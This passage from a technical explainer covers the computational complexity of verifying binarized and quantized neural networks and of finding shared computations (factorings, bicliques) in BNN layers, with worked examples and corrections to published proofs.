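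| −1 or above | +1 | +1 | 3 |

The original image belongs to class 3, so only a narrow band of colors fools the network. Random testing could easily miss it. (The paper's own table has class 1 in the first row as well, which doesn't follow from the weights.)

The algorithm goes through the positions one by one, computes the breakpoints for each, and runs the network on enough colors to cover every interval. Goyal and Dutta test each breakpoint and one color below the smallest. These tests are enough when every sum rises with c, because a sum of exactly 0 gives +1, so each breakpoint behaves like the interval above it. They can miss an output when a sum falls as c rises. For example, a neuron with sum 5 − c outputs +1 at its breakpoint, 5, and at every lower color, so the tests would miss the −1 output above 5. Testing each breakpoint, one color between each neighboring pair, and one color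 beyond each end fixes this and takes at most 2N + 1 tests.

Their running-time estimate also needs correcting. They estimate the time for one run by multiplying the widths of all the layers, which grows exponentially with depth. The time is actually proportional to the sum of the products of neighboring layers' widths, so the algorithm is polynomial, as they claim. For the MNIST network above and a 10 × 10 patch, there are 361 positions and at most 201 colors for each, so at most about 73,000 runs, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. If each pixel in the patch could be black or white independently, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ ways to fill it at each position.

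The theorem matters most for networks whose first layer takes finely graded pixels as input. With 8-bit pixels, a verifier could try all 256 colors, and with strictly binary inputs there are only two to try.

### Counting the bad inputs

Developers often want to know how common bad inputs are, because almost any trained network has some. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proves that counting them is #P-hard for BNNs. The class #P contains the problems of counting the certificates of an NP problem, such as the satisfying assignments of a formula. Counting can be hard even when deciding is easy. For example, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether a formula with two literals per clause is satisfiable, but counting its satisfying assignments is #P-hard.

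A reduction must preserve the number of solutions to transfer hardness from formulas to networks, and the construction printed by Baluta and colleagues does not. It gives an OR neuron with m literals a bias of m, so when t literals are true the sum is 2t, which is never negative, and the neuron always outputs +1. A bias of m − 1 would work. The construction also creates a separate input for every literal, so a variable that occurs in two clauses becomes two inputs, which can disagree. The theorem is still true, because Cheng and colleagues' corrected reduction gives each variable one input and holds the one extra input constant. Each satisfying assignment then corresponds to exactly one bad input to the network, so the two counts are equal.

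Estimating the count is also hard. Suppose a fast randomized algorithm could, with high probability, estimate any count to within, say, a factor of two. Its estimate would have to be 0 when the true count is 0 and positive otherwise, so the algorithm would also decide satisfiability. Baluta and colleagues conclude that no such algorithm exists unless NP equals RP, a class of problems that randomized algorithms can solve quickly. Few researchers expect the two classes to be equal. Random sampling doesn't avoid the difficulty, because if only one input in 2¹⁰⁰ is bad, a sample of any realistic size will almost certainly miss it. Practical counting tools call a SAT solver instead.

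The difficulty extends beyond binary networks to deep networks in general. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) shows that counting a deep network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete.

### Networks with more than one bit per value

Most compressed networks use 4 or 8 bits per value, and rounding can change what they compute. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with softsign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, softsign never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. A bit-exact verifier accounts for such effects by checking the arithmetic that the device actually performs.

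Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that bit-exact verification is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger. The hardness result depends on how the problem is stated, so it does not by itself show that rounding makes verification fundamentally harder.

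Henzinger and colleagues start from formulas with alternating quantifiers, like "for every x there is a y such that …". If k of the variables are universal, they use numbers 2ᵏ bits wide, with one bit for each combination of those variables' values, so a single number can hold a complete truth table. Writing down the width takes only about k bits, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. Guessing an input and running the network on it therefore no longer takes polynomial time.

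*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) identifies which assumptions cause the jump. It compares linear specifications, which are lists of linear inequalities, with bit-vector specifications, which can refer to individual bits.

| How the problem gives the precision | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
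| The network's weights are already in the format it runs in | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| The width is a separate binary number, fixed-point arithmetic | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| The width is a separate binary number, general floating-point arithmetic | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

Alsmann and colleagues attribute the jump to the richer specification language, but by their own results that language causes the jump only when the width is stated separately. An 8-bit network on an actual chip belongs in the top row. In terms of complexity class, it is no harder to verify than a BNN, and the same is true of ordinary networks with exact arithmetic and linear specifications.

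Tools for the bit-exact problem are nevertheless far behind. Manino and colleagues ran eight leading software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single activation functions to whole networks. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict on 11% and the wrong verdict on 3%.

### What this means for trained networks

NP-completeness concerns only the worst case. The hard networks in the proofs encode logical formulas, and their weights would not come from training on images of digits.

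NP-completeness doesn't mean that the worst case must take fully exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis that SAT requires such time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). However, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is plain exhaustive search on any input that fits in a computer.

A network's size doesn't reliably predict how long the solver will take. Cheng and colleagues asked whether any image could give two classes high scores at once on their smallest MNIST network. With the direct translation, the solver took a little over two minutes for thresholds of 18, 30 and 90, but at 60 it had not finished after 90 minutes. They suspect, from a similar case with traffic signs, that the hardest questions lie near the threshold where the answer changes from yes to no. This is plausible,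 since a solver can find a solution quickly when there are many and often finds a contradiction quickly when the required scores are extreme, but four thresholds on one network aren't enough to establish it. Results on a traffic sign benchmark in the 2026 verification contest are similarly uneven. Ladner and colleagues list several counterexamples that a tool found in one to four seconds, one that took 246 seconds, and other instances that remained unsolved.

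The choice of encoding can affect difficulty as much as the question does. On a 6-bit MNIST network, with each pixel allowed to change by up to four steps, Henzinger and colleagues' improved method settled 54 robustness questions, while the older encoding settled one using the same SAT solver. Most of the gain came from calculating each neuron's possible range of values in advance and removing cases that could never occur. A worst-case formula may not allow the shortcuts that a trained network does.

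Some network structures guarantee that verification is easy. If a BNN's first hidden layer has only three neurons and the property concerns only the outputs, a program can go through the inputs one at a time and record which combinations of the three neurons' counts are possible. With 784 inputs there are at most 785³, or about 480 million, combinations, and they produce at most eight patterns of first-layer outputs to try on the rest of the network. With 100 neurons this method is impractical. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) describes a similar divide for SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributed to a network's answer. Computing them for a BNN is NP-hard even at a constant depth but takes polynomial time at a constant width. The BNNs in verification experiments tend to be shallow and wide, so these results are of little help in verifying them.

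Experiments reflect the gap between deciding and counting. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang and colleagues' solver decided all 960 robustness questions in a standard collection within 75 seconds each. Their counter, which estimates the number of counterexamples, finished 868 of them within 5,000 seconds each.

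## What can neurons in a layer share, and how is the saving counted?

Neurons in a layer all read the same inputs, so if two neurons have the same weights on some of those inputs, those inputs add the same amount to both counts. Cheng and colleagues compute that amount once and use it for both neurons. They note that verifiers for floating-point networks can't do this.

The reason is the number of values a weight can take. Two neurons with random binary weights and 2,352 inputs, the size of the traffic sign images, have the same weight for about 1,176 inputs. With random 8-bit weights, they would have the same weight for about nine, and with 32-bit weights almost certainly for none. *UCNN* (Hegde, Yu and colleagues, 2018) gives a rule of thumb for larger groups. If weights take U distinct values, then G neurons can give an input U^G different combinations of weights, so overlaps are likely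 once there are more inputs than that. For 2,352 inputs, the rule allows groups of up to 11 binary neurons but not even a pair of 8-bit ones.

Trained weights are only slightly more alike than random ones. *Towards Fast and Energy-Efficient Binarized Neural Network Inference on FPGA* (Fu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) compared kernels, the small blocks of weights in a convolutional network, across three trained BNNs. Even after an algorithm had reordered the kernels to put similar ones next to each other, neighboring kernels matched on only 58.8% to 64.5% of their weights, compared with 50% by chance.

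### Factorings

A factoring is a pair (I, J), where I is a set of at least two neurons in one layer and J is a set of inputs on which all those neurons have the same weights. The weights may differ from input to input, but at each input in J they must be the same for every neuron in I. Cheng and colleagues define the saving from a factoring as (|I| − 1)·|J|, because the neurons would count |I|·|J| bits in total without sharing and count only |J| with it.

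Two factorings are non-overlapping if no weight belongs to both. If two factorings overlap, a neuron could use two shared counts that include the same input and so count it twice. The k-factoring problem is to choose k non-overlapping factorings in one layer with the greatest total saving. Each factoring is a block of agreeing weights in the layer's weight table, so the problem is related to finding bicliques in a graph.

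The paper's example has three neurons and six inputs. Input 0 is the bias, but it is simpler here to treat it as an ordinary input.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neurons 1 and 2 both have weight 1 on input 0 and weight 0 on input 2, so ({1,2}, {0,2}) is a factoring with a saving of 2. Neurons 2 and 3 have the same weights on inputs 1, 3, 4 and 5, so ({2,3}, {1,3,4,5}) is another, with a saving of 4. The two factorings don't overlap, and the total saving is 6 out of 18 weights. Neuron 2's whole count is the sum of the two shared counts.

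No other pair of factorings scores higher. To reach 7, all three neurons would have to share input 3, the only input on which they all agree. That would use one factoring, and the other couldn't cover the remaining inputs, because neurons 1 and 2 agree on some of them and neurons 2 and 3 agree on the others.

### Does the score measure the work avoided?

The saving only roughly matches the number of additions avoided. Cheng and colleagues don't examine this, and the calculations here are not theirs. Adding up |J| bits takes |J| − 1 additions, so a factoring avoids (|I| − 1)(|J| − 1) additions, which is |I| − 1 fewer than its saving. In the example, the three neurons need five additions each, or 15 in total. The two factorings avoid 1 and 3 of these, which leaves 11.

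The gap matters most when J contains a single input. Such a factoring has a saving of |I| − 1 but avoids no computation, because one bit needs no counting. With no limit on k, factorings of this kind achieve the highest total saving. At any input, the neurons with weight 1 can form one factoring and those with weight 0 another. If both weights occur among the m neurons, the two factorings have a combined saving of m − 2, the most possible at that input. A layer with 1,000 neurons and 2,352 inputs could therefore reach a total saving of at least 2,347,296 out of 2,352,000, or 99.8%, without any change to the circuit.

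The same thing happens in the small example. The last column below counts gates, using figures from *SAT-based Circuit Local Improvement* (Kulikov, Pechenev and Slezkin, 2021). The paper allows any two-input gate, including XOR, so a full adder has five gates, a half adder has two, and a circuit of adders that counts six bits has 17. The counts exclude the threshold tests.

| Arrangement | Total saving | Additions | Gates |
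|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0 | 15 | 51 |
| Six factorings with one input each | 7 | 15 | 51 |
| ({1,2}, {0,2}), ({2,3}, {1,4,5}), ({1,2,3}, {3}) | 7 | 12 | 44 |
| ({1,2}, {0,2}), ({2,3}, {1,3,4,5}) | 6 | 11 | 42 |

The arrangement with the lowest saving of the three that share has the smallest circuit.

A fixed k prevents the worst of this, and so does the search algorithm that Cheng and colleagues use, which adds at most one factoring per neuron. The error is also negligible for long shared stretches, since two neurons that share 1,176 inputs avoid 1,175 additions. But the score can still rank a useless factoring above a useful one. In a layer of 1,000 neurons with random weights, about 500 share a given weight on one input, which counts as a saving of 499 but avoids no additions. About 250 share a given pair of weights on two inputs, which counts as a saving of 498 and avoids 249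 additions.

Counting additions still overstates the saving from short factorings, because additions differ in size. A shared count is a binary number, and each neuron must still add its digits to the rest of its sum. Every full adder reduces the number of bits by one, so each extra neuron avoids only |J| full adders minus the number of digits in the count. That saves 291 full adders for 300 shared inputs, 4 for eight, and none for two. In *da4ml*, Sun, Que and colleagues (2025) account for this when sharing sums in networks for particle detectors at CERN. They estimate the size of an adder from the width of its inputs, and give more weight to sharing sums whose two inputs have many digit positions in common.

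The minimum number of gates isn't known exactly even for one neuron. Counting n bits with adders takes about 5n gates. According to Kulikov and colleagues, the best known construction takes about 4.5n, and the best proven lower bound is about 2.5n.

### Opposite weights

Neurons 1 and 3 agree only on input 3, so under the definition they have nothing worth sharing. But their weights are opposite on the other five inputs. If c of those five bits match neuron 1, then 5 − c match neuron 3, so a single count gives both numbers.

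The subtraction needs no gates. The count c has three binary digits, and inverting them gives 7 − c, which is 2 more than neuron 3 needs. The designer can raise neuron 3's threshold by 2 to compensate. The same works for any J, since inverting a count always gives |J| minus the count, plus a known constant.

This makes a large difference for two neurons with random weights. Suppose they have 2,352 inputs, and their weights agree on half and are opposite on the other half. Computed separately, the neurons need 4,702 additions. Sharing the half on which they agree reduces this to 3,527. If they also share the opposite half, they need only one count for each half and two final additions. The total is then 2,352 additions, one more than the first neuron needs alone.

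Other sharing methods include this case. Hegde and colleagues group inputs so that each neuron has the same weight for every input in a group, though that weight can differ between neurons. Sun and colleagues treat two neurons as close if the sum or difference of their weight vectors has few nonzero digits. They link close neurons into a tree, compute each from its neighbor by adding or subtracting a correction, and then look for sums that the corrections share.

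Applied to the three neurons, this approach needs seven operations:

1. Add x₀ and ¬x₂ to get a partial count P, then add the other four bits to get neuron 1's count. This takes five additions.
2. Neuron 3's count is 5 minus neuron 1's count, plus 2·¬x₃. This takes one.
3. Neuron 2's count is neuron 3's count plus 2P − 2. This takes one.

Doubling a binary number only shifts its digits, and the constants go into the thresholds. The circuit has 29 gates, counted as before, compared with 42 for the two factorings.

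### Counts built from shared counts

The non-overlap rule also excludes nesting, in which several shared counts are built from smaller shared counts. An extreme example comes from the Sylvester-Hadamard matrix, which Find and Boyar (2013) discuss in *Cancellation-Free Circuits in Unbounded and Bounded Depth*. The matrix starts as a single 1 and doubles in size at each step, with copies of the old matrix in three corners and an inverted copy in the fourth.

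Used as a layer of neurons, this matrix needs very few additions. If a row of the old matrix gives the count a on the left half of the inputs and b on the right half, the new matrix needs only a + b and a plus the opposite of b. Each doubling adds one addition per neuron, so a layer with 1,024 neurons and 1,024 inputs takes 10,240 additions instead of 1,047,552. Yet any two of its neurons agree on exactly half their inputs, so in a pairwise comparison they would seem no more alike than random neurons. Training is unlikely to produce such a layer, but the example shows how much saving a method can miss if it shares only separate blocks.

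Without subtraction, the general problem is known as ensemble computation. Given a collection of sets, the problem is to decide whether c disjoint unions are enough to build all of them from single elements, where any intermediate set can be reused. *Ensemble computation approach to the Hough transform* (2018) states the problem this way and notes that it is NP-complete. A neuron corresponds to the set of literals it counts, such as {x₀, x₁, ¬x₂, ¬x₃, x₄, ¬x₅} for neuron 1, and adding two counts corresponds to a disjoint union. The two factorings above thus build three sets with 11 unions.

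*Separating OR, SUM, and XOR Circuits* (Find, Göös and colleagues, 2013) uses the same correspondence to show that finding the smallest circuit of integer additions for an arbitrary 0/1 matrix is NP-hard. BNN layers are a special case, because each neuron's set contains exactly one of x and ¬x for every input x, so this result doesn't by itself imply that the problem is NP-hard for them.

A related problem replaces addition with XOR. A shortest linear program computes a given list of XOR sums in as few steps as possible, and since x ⊕ x = 0, a step can remove a variable as well as add one. *Accelerating XOR-based Erasure Coding using Program Optimization Techniques* (2021) has a neat example with four sums:

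- a ⊕ b
- a ⊕ b ⊕ c
- a ⊕ b ⊕ c ⊕ d
- b ⊕ c ⊕ d

Computed separately, the four sums a ⊕ b, a ⊕ b ⊕ c, a ⊕ b ⊕ c ⊕ d and b ⊕ c ⊕ d take eight XORs. Building the second from the first and the third from the second reduces this to five. Computing the fourth as the third ⊕ a, which cancels the a, reduces it to four. Find and Boyar give the same four sums and note that five is the minimum without cancellation. In counting, subtraction can likewise remove a term from a sum that has already been computed.

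This problem is NP-hard too. *CNOT-Distance is NP-complete under all-to-all connectivity* (2026) connects it to the classic hard problem of finding a graph's smallest vertex cover, the smallest set of vertices that touches every edge. The paper constructs one XOR sum for each edge of any given graph. The shortest program for these sums has exactly as many steps as the graph has edges plus the number of vertices in its smallest vertex cover.

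How much cancellation helps depends on the matrix. Find and Boyar prove that for some n × n matrices, the smallest XOR circuit without cancellation is larger than the smallest one with it by a factor of order n/log² n. But for most large matrices, the two are almost the same size. The proof is for XOR and doesn't automatically carry over to counts, where opposite weights are common.

### A guarantee for any weights

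The best arrangement is hard to find, but a simple one always saves computation in a wide layer. It divides the inputs into short segments, and each neuron has a pattern of weights on each segment. An 8-bit segment has only 256 possible patterns, so in a layer of 1,000 neurons, many must share a pattern with another neuron. The circuit computes the count for each pattern once, and each neuron adds up the counts for its own patterns.

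A layer with 1,000 neurons and 2,352 inputs has 294 segments. Counting one pattern takes seven additions, so the patterns take at most 294 × 256 × 7 = 526,848 additions. Each neuron then needs 293 additions to combine its segments, or 293,000 for the layer. The total is at most 819,848, compared with 2,351,000 without sharing, so the circuit avoids at least 65% of the additions whatever the weights are.

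Eight bits is not the best length for this simple version. Nesting also reduces the number of additions. The count for an 8-bit pattern is the sum of two 4-bit counts, each of which is the sum of two 2-bit counts, so all 256 patterns take 304 additions instead of 1,792. The last column of the table is based on this method.

| Segment length | Additions within segments | Additions across segments | Avoided | Avoided with nesting |
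|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28,224 | 587,000 | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| 6 | 125,440 | 391,000 | 78.0% | 81.9% |
| 8 | 526,848 | 293,000 | 65.1% | 83.7% |
| 10 | 2,115,004 | 235,000 | 0.0% | 79.0% |

At length 10 there are more possible patterns than neurons, so in the worst case no two neurons share a whole one.

The general bound follows from the same sum. With m neurons, n inputs and segments of b bits, there are about n/b segments. For each segment, computing the patterns takes fewer than b·2^b additions, and adding one pattern's result to each neuron's total takes about m more, so the total is below (n/b)(b·2^b + m). If b is the largest value for which b·2^b is at most m, the second factor is at most 2m and the total is at most 2mn/b. Since b is about log₂ m − log₂ log₂ m, the number of additions is of order mn/log m, compared with about mn when the neurons are computed separately.

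*Computational linear algebra over finite fields* (2012) describes this old idea as the "method of the four Russians" and uses it to multiply matrices. The method orders the patterns so that each differs from the previous one in a single position, and so takes only one operation. Find and Boyar cite a theorem of Lupanov that covers dividing the table either by inputs or by neurons, so the logarithm can be of m or n, whichever is larger.

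In *An Efficient Matrix Multiplication Algorithm for Accelerating Inference*, Dehghankar, Erfanian and Asudeh (2024) use the second way to run binary and ternary networks faster. They take a few neurons at a time and add together inputs when each of those neurons gives them the same weight. On random binary matrices with 65,536 rows and columns, their program was up to 29 times as fast as a standard multiplication routine written in the same language. *RSR-core* (2026) builds an engine for low-bit models on the same algorithm.

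For most weight tables, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Find and colleagues cite the standard argument that there are more matrices than small circuits. This layer has 2,352,000 weights, each an independent bit if the weights are random. Naming the two inputs of each adder in a circuit takes about 34 bits per adder at the relevant size. Most such layers therefore need at least roughly 70,000 additions, about 3% of the original number. The nested segments use 382,000, so a better search might reduce the count further, and trained weights may have regularities that random ones lack.

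The guarantee is weaker when the saving is counted in gates. Without sharing, the layer takes about 11.7 million gates. Sharing segments of eight reduces this by only a third, because every neuron still has to add up 294 four-bit counts. Segments of seven remove half the gates, because a count up to 7 fits in three bits.

ABC's structural hashing may remove much of that half automatically. In a layer this wide, with random weights and the inputs in the same order for every neuron, it would remove about 45% of the full adders before any search for factorings begins.

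## Why is the best grouping NP-hard to find?

Fixed segments don't account for which neurons agree. A search for the best factorings would, but Cheng and colleagues prove that finding even the single best one in a layer is NP-hard. This is the k-factoring problem with k = 1, so the general problem is at least as hard. Their proof uses a graph problem already known to be hard.

### Maximum edge biclique

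A bipartite graph has vertices on two sides, left and right, and each edge joins a left vertex to a right one. A biclique consists of some left vertices and some right vertices, with an edge between every chosen left vertex and every chosen right one. A biclique with p left vertices and q right vertices has p·q edges. The maximum edge biclique problem (MEB) is to find the biclique with the most edges.

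For example, take two left vertices, P and Q, and five right vertices, 1 to 5. P has edges to all five, and Q has edges only to 1, 2 and 3.

| Biclique | Vertices | Edges | Largest by |
|---|---|---|---|
| P with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 5 | number of vertices |
| P, Q with 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | number of edges |
| P, Q with 1, 2 | 4 | 4 | equal sides |

De Montgolfier and Torfs (2025) point out in *Maximum Biclique for Star1,2,3-free and Bounded Bimodularwidth Twin-free Bipartite Graphs* that "maximum biclique" can mean any of these three problems. The version that maximizes the number of vertices can be solved in polynomial time, but the other two are NP-complete.

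The vertex version is easy because a biclique can't contain both ends of a missing edge. Q has no edge to 4 or 5, so a biclique must leave out either Q or both 4 and 5. Leaving out as few vertices as possible is a matching problem, which computers solve quickly. Here the answer is to leave out Q. When the goal is to keep as many edges as possible instead, the number of edges lost by leaving out a vertex depends on which other vertices are in the biclique. Leaving out Q loses three edges, but leaving out 4 and 5 loses only two.

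The status of the edge version was open until Peeters (2003), in *The maximum edge biclique problem is NP-complete*, gave a proof. It starts from CLIQUE, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a graph has K vertices that all have edges to one another. Peeters assumes that the graph has exactly 2K vertices, since adding vertices brings any other case into this form, and builds a bipartite graph from it:

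- The left side has the 2K vertices of the original graph.
- The right side has one vertex for each edge of the original graph, plus K²/2 − K spare vertices.
- A right vertex that stands for an original edge connects to every left vertex except the two ends of that edge. A spare connects to every left vertex.

If the original graph has a clique of K vertices, the other K vertices on the left form a biclique with the spares and the K(K − 1)/2 edges inside the clique on the right, because none of those edges touches the chosen left vertices. This biclique has K³ − 3K²/2 edges. Peeters shows that without a clique of K vertices, every biclique has fewer. For K = 4, there are eight left vertices and four spares. Some biclique then has 40 edges if the graph has a clique of four vertices, and otherwise none has more than 36. The spares are necessary because without them a clique would guarantee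 only a biclique with 24 edges, and some graphs without a clique would also have one that large.

*On the Computational Complexity of (Extended) Threshold Dimension and (Semi-)Ladder Index* (2026) gives a more recent proof, which reduces directly from 3SAT. Each side of the bipartite graph has a vertex for every way of setting two of the formula's n variables. Two settings on opposite sides share an edge if they neither contradict each other nor violate a clause. A satisfying assignment gives one setting for each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of variables on each side. Together, these settings form a biclique with (n(n − 1)/2)² edges, which is the size to look for.

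### Every factoring is a biclique

We can relate bicliques to neurons by picking one neuron in a layer as a reference, r. We then draw a bipartite graph with the other neurons on the left and the inputs on the right, and join a neuron to an input if its weight there equals r's. The neurons in a biclique of this graph have the same weights as r on all the biclique's inputs, so they also have the same weights as one another. Adding r to them gives a factoring. The saving formula counts all but one of the factoring's neurons, and the biclique contains all of them except r, so the saving equals the number of edges in the biclique.

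This also works in reverse, because removing r from any factoring that contains it leaves a biclique. The best factoring that contains r is therefore exactly the maximum edge biclique of r's graph. For the three neurons and six inputs in the previous section's example, the graphs are:

| Reference | Edges | Best biclique | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | neuron 2 to inputs 0, 2, 3; neuron 3 to input 3 | neuron 2 with 0, 2, 3 | 3 |
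| Neuron 2 | neuron 1 to inputs 0, 2, 3; neuron 3 to inputs 1, 3, 4, 5 | neuron 3 with 1, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Neuron 3 | neuron 1 to input 3; neuron 2 to inputs 1, 3, 4, 5 | neuron 2 with 1, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |

The best single factoring has a saving of 4, and it appears twice because either of its neurons can be the reference. In general, a program that solves MEB can find the best factoring in a layer of m neurons by running m times, so 1-factoring takes at most m times as much work as MEB. A proof that 1-factoring is hard has to reduce MEB to 1-factoring, by turning any graph into a layer.

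### From a graph to a layer

Cheng and colleagues create one neuron for each left vertex and one input for each right vertex. For every edge, they connect the corresponding neuron and input with weight 1. They then add a neuron with weight 1 on every input.

The extra neuron serves as r. Since it agrees with every other neuron wherever that neuron has a weight, it can join any factoring without reducing the number of shared inputs. In the paper's example, the largest biclique has two left and two right vertices, and so four edges. The corresponding factoring has three neurons, including the extra one, and two inputs, so its saving is (3 − 1)·2 = 4. Without the extra neuron, the saving would be only 2, and a biclique with a single left vertex would not correspond to a factoring, because a factoring needs at least two neurons.

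The best saving in the layer thus equals the number of edges in the largest biclique, so 1-factoring is at least as hard as MEB.

This proof does not cover fully connected layers, however. It creates weights only for the edges of the graph, so a neuron has no connection to many of the inputs. Cheng and colleagues' definition of a BNN allows missing connections, so the theorem is correct as stated. But in a fully connected layer, every neuron is connected to every input, so a missing edge must also become a weight, and the only value left is −1.

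Two neurons' weights can match at −1 as well as at +1. For example, in a graph with two left vertices, n right vertices and no edges, the largest biclique has no edges. But the two corresponding neurons both have weight −1 on all n inputs, so the saving is n. The best factoring therefore no longer gives the size of the largest biclique.

In a fully connected layer, it is still NP-hard to find the best factoring that contains a particular neuron. If the extra neuron has weight +1 everywhere, its graph of agreements is exactly the original graph. This does not prove that finding the best factoring overall is NP-hard, because that factoring might not include the extra neuron.

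### Similar problems in biology

Biologists use biclustering to look for the same kind of pattern in tables of gene activity, where the rows might be genes and the columns experiments. Lonardi, Szpankowski and Yang (2004) proved in *Finding Biclusters by Random Projections* that finding the block with the largest area in which all the rows are identical is NP-complete.

Area counts every row in the block, whereas the saving counts all but one. To keep this difference from affecting which block is best, we make n + 1 copies of each neuron in a layer with n inputs. A block that had area s and |J| columns before copying then gives a saving of (n + 1)s − |J| when it includes every copy of its neurons. Since |J| is at most n, a block with a larger original area always gives a larger saving.

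The number of different symbols in the table matters more. With unlimited symbols, hardness follows easily from MEB, because each missing edge can have its own symbol, so no two rows agree there. A proof for BNNs has to work with only two symbols, because the weights are binary.

*On Approximating String Selection Problems with Outliers* (Boucher, Landau and colleagues, 2012) does prove hardness with two symbols, but for a slightly different problem. The task is to find as many strings as possible from a list that agree in all but k positions. For neurons, this means finding the largest group that shares at least a certain number of inputs.

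Their proof turns a graph into a table with one column for each vertex. Each edge becomes a row with a 1 in the columns for its two ends and 0 elsewhere, and one extra row is all zeros. If the selected rows may differ in k columns, one can choose k vertices and take the rows for all the edges between them, plus the row of zeros. Boucher and colleagues show that no other kind of selection gives more rows, so the largest number of rows is one more than the largest number of edges between any k vertices. Anyone who can find that number can also determine whether the graph has a clique of k vertices.

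A fast algorithm for this problem would also find the best factoring, by trying every possible number of shared inputs and comparing the savings. But a fast algorithm for the best factoring wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, because the best saving might occur at a number of inputs where the largest group is easy to find. The result therefore doesn't quite prove that finding the best factoring for BNNs is NP-hard.

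### Closing the gap

The graphs in Peeters' proof give nearly the same table as Boucher and colleagues', and they do settle the question for fully connected layers. The short argument below does not come from a published proof.

The layer has one input for each of the 2K vertices of the original graph. It has one neuron for each edge, one for each spare, and the extra neuron. The extra neuron and the neurons for the spares have weight +1 on every input. The neuron for an edge has weight −1 on the inputs for the two ends of that edge and +1 on all other inputs.

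If a group of neurons shares only +1 weights, the extra neuron can join it without penalty. The saving then equals the number of edges in a biclique of Peeters' graph, as intended.

Suppose a group shares a −1 at some vertex v. Every neuron in the group then represents an edge that ends at v. If the group has x neurons, the other ends of their edges are x different vertices, and at each of these one neuron has −1 and the rest have +1. The neurons differ on those x inputs, so the group shares at most 2K − x inputs and saves at most (x − 1)(2K − x), which is never more than K² − K. For K = 4 this limit is 12, far below the 40 that a clique guarantees, and the difference grows with K.

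Agreement on −1 therefore never saves enough to matter. The layer has a factoring with a saving of at least K³ − 3K²/2 exactly when the original graph has a clique of K vertices, so 1-factoring is NP-hard for fully connected layers too. Checking whether a proposed factoring reaches a given saving is easy, so the yes/no version is NP-complete.

### A construction for any graph

Peeters' graphs are enough to prove NP-hardness, but results about approximating MEB concern other graphs. Extending those results to fully connected layers requires a construction that works for every graph.

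One way is to copy each left vertex into N neurons and each right vertex into t inputs. An edge becomes an N × t block of +1 weights, and a missing edge becomes a block of random signs. In a random block, the probability that p particular neurons agree on q particular inputs is 2^(−(p−1)q). There are at most 2^(N+t) ways to choose the neurons and inputs, so with high probability (p − 1)q is not much larger than N + t for any choice that agrees. But all N·t weights in an edge's block agree, so with enough copies, the accidental agreements are an arbitrarily small share of the total.

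*Inapproximability of Maximum Weighted Edge Biclique and Its Applications* (Tan, 2007) used this trick for a different problem, finding the biclique with the largest total weight when edges have weights of −1, 0 or 1. Tan copied both sides of the graph and replaced the zeros with random signs, so the proof relies on randomness. *Low Rank Approximation of Binary Matrices* (2015) removed the randomness with Hadamard matrices, such as the Sylvester-Hadamard matrix in the previous section.

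The same replacement works for factorings, although neither paper considers them. The construction uses M × M blocks, where M is a power of two. It replaces each missing edge with a Hadamard matrix and adds one neuron with weight +1 on every input. An inequality in the 2015 paper implies that if p rows of a Hadamard matrix agree on q columns, then p·q is at most M.

Given any factoring in this layer, we call a vertex heavy if the factoring includes more than √M of its copies. A heavy left vertex and a heavy right vertex must have an edge between them, because otherwise p·q would exceed M in their block. The heavy vertices therefore form a biclique. Each edge of the biclique adds at most M² to the saving, and every other block adds at most M√M.

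For a graph with three left and four right vertices, M = 256 is large enough. The layer then has 769 neurons and 1,024 inputs. Each edge of the biclique contributes at most 65,536 to the saving, and the other blocks, at most 12 of them, contribute no more than 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 in total. The number of edges in the largest biclique is the best saving divided by 65,536, rounded down. In general, M has to be larger than the square of the number of blocks, so the layer's size stays polynomial in the size of the graph.

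### Layers where the best factoring is easy to find

The hard layers in these proofs encode cliques, and a trained layer might be much easier. Once the neurons in a factoring are fixed, the best set of inputs is every input on which they agree, so the hard part is choosing the neurons. A layer with 20 neurons has about a million possible groups, and a computer can try them all. A layer with 100 neurons has about 10³⁰, which is far too many to try.

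Searching is also fast if the groups are small. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. If each neuron has 2,352 inputs, an ordinary computer can compare them all in well under a minute.

If the weights are random, the search doesn't need to consider groups larger than three. The table gives estimates for a layer of this size, based on the binomial distribution.

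| Neurons in the group | Inputs shared on average | Inputs shared by the best group | Saving of the best group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,176 | about 1,290 | about 1,290 |
| 3 | 588 | about 710 | about 1,420 |
| 4 | 294 | about 406 | about 1,220 |

Larger groups save even less, because each additional neuron roughly halves the number of shared inputs. The largest possible group that shares one input has a saving of less than 1,000.

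Trained weights may contain larger groups that such a search would miss. Finding the best single factoring also does not solve the k-factoring problem for larger k, because the best group of three may use weights that several other good factorings need.

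## Can a nearly best grouping be found quickly?

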